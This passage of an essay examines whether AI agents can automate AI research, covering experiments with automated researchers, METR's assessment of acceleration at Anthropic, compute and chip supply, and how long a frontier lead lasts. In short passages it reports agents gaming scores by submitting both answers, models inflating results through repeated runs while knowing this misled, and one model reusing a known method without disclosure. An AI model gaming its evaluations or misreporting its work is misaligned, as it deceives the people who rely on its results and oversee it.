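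Shared weaknesses also make copies worse at checking each other. If each reviewer misses one error in five, three reviewers with unrelated weaknesses will all miss the same error less than 1% of the time, but three with identical weaknesses will all miss it 20% of the time. The same problem affects any debate between copies, and also debate inside a single model, where all the voices have the same training.

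Trammell considers the similarity between copies of today's AI models a severe limitation, one that would remain even if every copy were as clever as Einstein. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Wen and colleagues measured this similarity in their experiment, where nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weak one. They had Claude sort every idea the agents proposed into one of eleven families, such as filtering the data or combining several models. At each stage, they calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix,

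**H = −Σ p log₂ p**

where p is the share of agents working on each family. H is zero if all nine agents work on the same family and about 3.2 if they all work on different ones. If six work on one family and three on another, it is 0.9.

When the agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Wen and colleagues call this "entropy collapse". They prevented it by giving each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from. These agents improved faster and ended with a better score, but with only one team of nine in each condition, the difference could be due to luck.

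Some other remedies worked less well. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool was still heavily weighted toward the same favorites. More rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Wen and colleagues also considered evolutionary search, where a program keeps and alters ideas according to their scores. This can push effort toward neglected directions, but it uses only the score, whereas an agent can read the training logs, see that an idea failed because of a bad setting, and try again.

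A short list of directions was enough to make nine copies work more like a varied team. This is encouraging for a small project, since one person can write such a list. But writing a million different directions would be much harder, and people can only write directions they have already thought of. Trammell expects developers to solve this eventually by training copies differently and letting them learn from different experiences, so that AI teams become more varied than human ones.

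Easy sharing makes copies attractive, but it can reduce variety. In Derex and Boyd's experiments with people, partly connected groups did best because separate clusters found different solutions. A project could keep its agents apart for a while, but they would then repeat more of each other's failures.

### Why research taste may count for more than numbers

Research taste is skill in choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. It matters most when a laboratory has more ideas than it can test. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 1,000 experiments, and one idea in a hundred leads to an improvement. If it picks ideas at random, it finds about ten improvements. A million extra copies of an AI system that propose more ideas of the same quality don't change this number. If the laboratory's researchers choose well enough that one experiment in ten succeeds, it finds about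 a hundred improvements. Finding that many by picking at random would take ten times as many chips.

In the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and skeptics often expected coming up with research ideas to be harder to automate than carrying them out. Many thought AI lacked creativity. Two said AI can easily produce plenty of ideas, and the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. Another said most ideas are mediocre and a few have a very large effect. If so, the ability to recognize those few is very valuable.

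Forecasters can represent research taste as a multiplier on the value of each experiment, separate from the number of researchers. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, includes research taste in a forecasting model. Trammell borrows the term from that model to describe how each copy of an AI system could become a better researcher, and he expects AI to improve at this much faster than people can. His limit doesn't apply to this kind of growth in the same way, because choosing better experiments doesn't require coordinating more researchers.

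If taste remains a human job, the number of humans matters again. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out how much research is possible when AI labor is unlimited but people still have to do some of the tasks. AI does a share α of the tasks, and L people move to the rest. The most that the whole operation can achieve is

**L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))**

where σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. With σ at 0.5 and AI doing 99% of the tasks, the limit is 10,000 times L. Ten people could then do as much as 100,000 researchers without AI, and 2,000 people as much as 20 million. If tasks are harder to substitute, with σ at 0.2, ten people could match only about 3,200.

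A team of ten could accomplish an enormous amount, but its limit would still be 200 times lower than that of a laboratory with 2,000 people. This calculation assumes that people are interchangeable, which is least plausible for research taste. If the remaining work is to choose a few research directions, ten people with excellent judgment might do it better than 2,000 with ordinary judgment.

AI may also acquire taste. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than people at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Wen and colleagues doubt that taste is always necessary. If good taste means only picking directions that turn out well, they argue, trying a wide variety might work just as well. In their experiment, a method that sounded elegant could perform worse than a much simpler one. But each of their training runs took less than two hours,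 so the agents could guess wrong many times, which a laboratory can't do when a training run takes three months.

### Ideas and execution in three experiments

Wen and colleagues gave their agents a problem with an automatic score, the kind of problem where taste matters least. The weak supervisor was a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the strong student was a model with 4 billion, and the task was to judge which of two chat responses people would prefer. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked.

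The agents' score of 97%, compared with 23% for the researchers, somewhat overstates how much better their ideas were. The researchers only tuned four methods from earlier papers, whereas the agents could invent new ones and had much more time. The agents also found ways to cheat that nobody had predicted, such as submitting both possible answers to a test question to see which one raised the score. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on other tasks. The best one worked on both mathematics and programming, the other only on mathematics. A third method, which they tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

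Still, the agents had some good ideas, including several in directions the researchers had expected to fail. They found these mostly by testing. Many of the ideas Claude had written in advance sounded sensible but didn't work, so the agents did better when they could drop an idea after an early bad result.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role humans still played in this work. But people also chose the problem and built the test. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck.

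A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covered ten kinds of bad behavior that existing tests could measure, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods reduced all ten significantly. For deception, the best method also beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This makes it less likely that the April result was a fluke, but the agents again had a specific score to improve.

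In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research tasks that had no built-in score. They gave an agent the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, and asked each paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate funds for experiments.

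The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing that was very hard to understand. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, said the agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed.

The agents did all the engineering with almost no help. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed some of their coauthors beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and the authors recognized them as similar to their own early approaches.

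The agents' problems began when those ideas failed. The agent on the second question ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, using small or artificial tests, and then spent most of the remaining time defending a negative result. The agent on the first question had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Other AI systems, including a copy of the same model, reviewed the work and pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

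A critic with the same training as a researcher can therefore still notice the researcher's mistakes, at least when it sees only the finished paper. The agents lacked the judgment to treat some criticisms as fatal and start again. More copies wouldn't obviously have supplied that judgment, since the agents could already create fresh copies with no knowledge of the failed approach and rarely used them for that purpose.

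Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found better data but spent its whole budget in about two days, and it made nearly all the same mistakes. This suggests that mixing models from different companies doesn't guarantee a varied team.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders had already argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon. They acknowledge this, and they published the reviews so that others could check their interpretation. The low scores leave little doubt that these two papers were bad, but other kinds of AI research may need less of the judgment that the agents lacked.

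In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. This task is closer to the discoveries that would drive an intelligence explosion. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced the method that people had invented. In the usual approach, a model tries a problem and receives a single score, which contains little information about where it went wrong. The new method also uses written feedback, such as an error message from a program, and turns it into more detailed guidance for the model.

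Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't seen this work. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye's adjustment for this reduced the figure to 15%, and Sol seemed to have achieved that by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. This result may understate what Anthropic's models could do, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues note.

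Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their own records show that they knew this was misleading. A person would therefore have to check every result, which ten people can't do for a million agents.

Newer models already knew the human method from their training data, so they only had to carry it out. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of it without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to use it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original. So execution was also a problem here, even though the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had handled all the engineering. Getting a program to run is easier than getting a new training method to work, which can involve many small choices that a published paper doesn't explain.

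These results may not hold for long. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

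## How much of the research work AI does inside the laboratories

Experiments on automated researchers test what agents can do with little human involvement. At the frontier developers, people and agents work together, and an intelligence explosion would probably start from that arrangement. These companies have begun to publish figures on how much the agents contribute, and in November 2026 METR reported its findings from inside one of them.

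### What the developers report

Claude wrote a few percent of Anthropic's code before February 2025, when the company previewed Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write, edit and run programs. The share was above 80% by May 2026 and above 90% in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026), which takes the September figure from the company's securities filing. Anthropic found that the amount of code each engineer added per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then reached eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Infobae reports that it was more than 45 times that level in the third quarter.

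Leading a research project is harder than writing its code. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

OpenAI published its account the same month, reporting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. Patel adds that among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of users increased their agent use from about $1,000 each a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million per researcher. OpenAI must think the help is valuable, but the figure measures an input to research rather than its results.

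Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This is impressive, but the test suits AI unusually well because it has a fixed goal and a result that a computer can check immediately.

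### From lines of code to research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's eightfold figure in July 2026 to estimate "researcher uplift", the factor by which AI increases what a researcher gets done. His simplest model divides the job into coding and everything else, and assumes that AI helps only with coding:

**U = M^β**

Here U is the uplift, M is the growth in code output, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is √8, or about 2.8. The uplift is much smaller than the growth in code output because thinking, writing and discussion don't increase along with the code.

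The answer might seem to depend on how easily more coding can make up for less of everything else. Economists would again call this σ. If it can't, researchers move their time to other tasks, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much. If it can, they spend nearly the whole day coding, and a modest speedup explains the same output. Kwa shows that the two effects almost cancel when M is near 7.4. They don't cancel at 45, as the same formula shows when applied to the later figure:

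| σ | Coding speedup behind 8 times the code | Uplift with 8 times the code | Uplift with 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.91 | 12.2 |

Code output per engineer is therefore a much weaker indicator of research now than it was in the spring, even if the new code is as good as the old.

Kwa gives three reasons why an eightfold increase in code may overstate the uplift from AI. First, AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers added about 1.8 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI, and dividing 8 by 1.8 gives about 4.4. Second, people generate code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. Third, some people may generate code because it's fun. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5, though some of his colleagues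 at METR disagree.

Researchers' own estimates don't settle the matter. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in a March 2026 poll of 130 people, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking. The author considered a gain that large very unlikely.

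People also seem to confuse speed with value. In METR's May survey (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of between 1.4 and 2. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about the same amount. An earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provides even weaker evidence. METR (2026) criticized its small sample and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

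### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring how fast the models improve is more informative. METR had staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its conclusions on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

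The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty in the figure. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

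The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. METR also had scores for unreleased Anthropic models, which made a lasting change more plausible. But when METR added other developers' models, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

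Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Few people had expected Anthropic to double its pace. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI timelines, had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current increase in pace, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. The staff it interviewed disagreed with each other. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

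Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR found no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports the conclusion more cautiously, saying that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, and a company whose supply triples every year may not have reached the point where compute holds it back. The finding therefore doesn't mean that progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

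### The redactions

Outsiders cannot check the analysis of bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted it. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. It told METR that it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. If Anthropic's reason is sincere, the company believes that rivals could quickly use its methods, which is closer to Hanson's view than to Yudkowsky's.

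Anthropic was about to sell shares and, as the blogger invertedpassion (2026) points out in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, had an interest in appearing to accelerate. But its earlier public statements understated the speedup. In its August risk report, covered in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa writes that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below two times and called a higher figure plausible. One indicator in that version implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

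The number two matters because Anthropic crosses a threshold in its safety policy when progress runs at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, provided AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic therefore had reasons to report a low number as well as a high one.

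### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Compute hasn't sped up, so algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast as before. If each used to supply half of the progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast. She allows a range of two to three.
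2. Better algorithms need both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup in algorithms is only the square root of the speedup in labor. Labor must therefore have sped up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, she arrives at about ten.

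She means that each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside, not that each now has the output of a ten-person team. She adds that Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved this by hiring any number of people. The growth model helps show why. With λ at 0.5 and compute left aside, a laboratory would need a hundred times as many researchers to match a staff that works ten times as fast.

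Staff at Anthropic told METR that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which Cotra says fits her estimate surprisingly well. But the figure comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra's calculation also magnifies any error in the overall speedup it starts from. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the first two steps of the calculation turn 1.3 into a labor speedup of about 2.6 and 3 into one of 25.

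Cotra expects the process to compound, because better AI would speed up the researchers, who would then build better AI sooner. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes this possibility very seriously, but warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration would greatly change the timing.

### Naam's weak loop

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) he argues that this feedback loop is far too weak to run away, and would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. He thinks that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. Cotra's third step also relies on ideas getting harder to find, but she infers that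 AI must be helping enormously, while Naam infers that the growing difficulty uses up the help.

It is possible to compare these positions with a simple calculation. Suppose that new chips and new staff would improve AI by 1%, that this improvement speeds up research enough to add another 0.5%, that this adds another 0.25%, and so on. The total is 2%. If s is the strength of the loop, meaning the further improvement that each improvement brings about, the loop multiplies progress by

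**1 / (1 − s)**

and it sustains itself only when s reaches 1.

Naam estimates that s is between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI should have made progress at most 25% faster. METR's best guess is that progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and would be 1.2 times as fast without AI. That means AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7, which puts s at 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration puts s at 0.6, because it has a gain of 9% per index point where 15% would be enough. The calculation assumes that progress has settled into a steady pace, but a sudden increase in AI's help can push the pace higher for a while.

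Naam published his essay in late September, when outsiders had little evidence besides released models, and he argued partly that nobody was seeing signs of acceleration. METR's findings count against that argument and suggest that he underestimated the loop's strength. They don't refute his main conclusion, because a loop with a strength of 0.4 can nearly double the pace and still depend entirely on a growing supply of chips and people. A small project without that growing supply would slow down, even with the same AI systems.

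This reassurance may not last, because s probably isn't fixed. The loop multiplies progress by 2.5 when s is 0.6 and by 5 when s is 0.8. As AI takes over more of the research, s could rise from 0.6 to 0.8 without much warning. Naam himself says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel reached a forecast similar to Cotra's, but for different reasons. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind after watching AI solve a series of famous mathematical problems, although it still showed little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields.

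Patel thinks this weakness will matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and often value a proof mainly for the ideas it leads to. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, which they can test directly. Progress then depends on persistence and on connecting ideas from neighboring fields, and AI is good at both. Patel's example is the transformer. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas.

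Patel expects that once AI systems match the best people at this kind of research, one year will bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

The most serious objection came from a reader, Cindy Wu, who wrote that the hard part is defining the score. Someone has to turn a vague goal into something a computer can measure, and do it well enough that the AI can't cheat. In his replies to critics, Patel suggests several general measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on text written up to 1700 could work out general relativity.

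These are reasonable measures of the finished product, but some of them would be slow to inform the next experiment, since a full-scale training run can take months. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also did badly on research that had no built-in score. Owen and Bye tested agents on work that was scored, and those agents inflated their scores.

Wu also argued that much of the progress comes from data. Patel agrees, but says that the text used for pretraining improved mostly through better filtering and better synthetic data, which AI researchers can handle without knowing any other field. He is probably right about pretraining, but later in training, models practice on simulated jobs that people from those professions help design. Invertedpassion describes companies that hire an expert in, say, leveraged buyouts to build a realistic exercise and write the rules for grading it,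 and puts the industry that sells such material at $10 billion. Agents are beginning to take over parts of this work, including interviewing the experts, but it still requires someone who knows the job.

Even people who disagree with Patel no longer dismiss the possibility. He brought two of them together for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%.

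### What the staff still do

People at Anthropic still choose problems, judge results and decide when to give up on an approach. In engineering, they set the goal and Claude increasingly finds the method. They also review Claude's work, and Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Claude already does some of the reviewing. According to Anthropic's own analysis, an automated check of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

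Claude is also getting better at the human part of the work, deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's choice or the researcher's was better. It preferred the choice of the best Claude model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These results don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because the test included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. The improvement over five months is better evidence of progress, provided that the judge doesn't simply prefer the way another copy of Claude thinks.

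Cotra proposes a blunter test in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026). She would call AI research fully automated if the leading company fired all its technical staff and progress slowed by less than 25%. A much earlier milestone comes when AI can make any progress by itself, however slowly. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

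Cotra writes that the developers' human workforce is still growing at about the same percentage rate as before, which means they add more people each year than the year before. That fits the early, growing phase of Fourie's model. Anthropic thinks that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, but it has so far used its own gains to do more research rather than employ fewer researchers.

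## What a small group would still need, and who could control the result

A company of 100 people that does the work of 1,000 saves a lot on salaries, but its automated researchers still need chips and electricity. Most of this compute belongs to other companies, which can raise the price or refuse to supply it. Growth models of AI research leave out this dependence because they treat compute as a stock that the laboratory already has.

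### Chips, power and money

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. A rich investor could pay for one such run, but developing a model costs far more than training the final version. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final training runs of the models it released.

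Automating the researchers wouldn't remove most of the cost either. For GPT-4 and other leading models of its time, Epoch AI put research staff at 29 to 49% of development costs, hardware at 47 to 67% and energy at 2 to 6%. Spending on compute has risen steeply since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

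Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The unit is the Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip.

| Developer | Equivalent number of H100s | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
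| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The five developers in the table probably used less than half of the world total, so a newcomer with money could find chips to rent.

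At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, renting an H100 for a year costs about $17,500. A small team with $1 billion, which Safe Superintelligence had in 2024, could therefore rent about 57,000 of them for a year, or 3% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If the number of automated researchers is proportional to compute, Chan and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI implies that the team could run the equivalent of about 650,000 researchers, but only if it used every chip to run them and none for experiments. The team could easily have more automated researchers than it could keep busy.

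OpenAI's compute also grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the same 57,000 chips would be less than 1% of its total a year later. Electricity would be a smaller problem for the team. OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Three percent of that would supply about 50,000 homes.

Renting also gives the owner of the chips some control over the tenant. Anthropic rents from Google, which trains competing models. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent a whole data center, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from xAI, another competitor (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). The cloud companies depend on chip designers such as Nvidia, on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and on the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the finest patterns on the chips. If a cloud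 company knew what a team was doing and thought it dangerous, it could cut the team off within minutes. TSMC and ASML could only stop the team from getting more chips later.

### Training data and other people's ideas

Chan and colleagues write that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around the shortage by having models learn from their own attempts, which a computer can check. Some AI research can be checked this way too, since an agent can change a training program and see whether it runs faster. A small group could therefore produce much of the data its automated researchers need to improve at AI research. It would have more trouble producing data for biology, where feedback is slow and expensive, and for professions whose practitioners now help design the exercises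 that models train on.

A small group would also need ideas from its competitors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three strategies that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might use to stay close to them.

a) It could invent better methods than the leaders do. Scarcity encourages efficiency, and DeepSeek has produced some notable innovations. But testing ideas takes compute, and the leaders can hire away the people who have them. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

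b) It could copy what the leaders find. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Knowing that something is possible helps a great deal, even without the details.

c) It could train its model on the output of a better one, which people in the field loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

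Distillation seems to help most. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably less than ten. It works less well for small models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics test. Of the models trained on R1's output, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

Copying doesn't remove the need for experiments either. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers following the leaders, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

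A team that works in complete secrecy can still read what others publish and use their models. But it loses informal exchanges with outside researchers, as well as new colleagues who know what failed elsewhere. That loss matters, but it is much smaller than the one the Tasmanians suffered when rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia.

### Three types of explosion

How many outsiders an intelligence explosion needs depends on how much of the supply chain has to speed up. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought separate three cases in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025):

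1. In a software intelligence explosion, only the software improves. A single developer with enough chips could do this alone, with a few thousand employees or possibly far fewer.
2. In an explosion that includes chip technology, AI also designs better chips and better ways of making them. The developer then needs chip designers, manufacturers such as TSMC and the makers of factory equipment. This means at least several large firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and elsewhere.
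3. In an explosion that includes full production, AI and robots also build more chip factories, along with the power stations and mines that supply them. Thousands of firms would have to take part, and so would the governments that control the land and the permits.

Each case includes the ones before it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect a software explosion to be the most sudden and to concentrate power the most. An explosion that includes full production would take longer to start but could go much further, and would give countries with a lot of industry more influence.

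The limited chip supply may force a small group to start with the software case, and perhaps to stop there. Total spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. OpenAI and Anthropic have quadrupled their compute each year partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply, which has only tripled each year. In Epoch AI's illustration, if two companies with 20% of the world's compute keep growing a third faster than the total, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the whole chip industry. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the world would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centers every year, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. By then the explosion would be of the third type, and far too large for a small group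 to carry out by itself.

### How long a lead has lasted

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. How far the best open-weight model lags behind the best closed one gives a rough idea of how long a frontier developer's lead lasts before everyone has an equivalent model.

Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better. The average lag was four months. This standard is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the simulations that allow for error in the scores. If catching up requires the higher estimated score, the lag is six months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025.

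On a typical day, the best open model was 8 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so an 8-point lead corresponds to software about 3.4 times as efficient. That lead is commercially useful, but far smaller than the thousandfold advantage that one decisive trick might bring.

The true lag is probably longer than four months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their makers work harder to raise their public scores. Leading developers also don't release some of their best models, so Epoch AI can't score them.

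Events over the summer pointed the other way. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released an open model that rivaled Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 on important tests, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports. Both can be true, because a model can match its rivals on general tests and still be worse at hacking. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also judged two of the new open models capable of much of the programming and agent work that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

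Open models also help a small group directly, because it can download one and run automated researchers on rented chips without asking a frontier developer for access. Nobody at that developer can read the group's conversations or close its account. The group's automated researchers would start only a few months behind the leaders' in quality, but it could run far fewer experiments.

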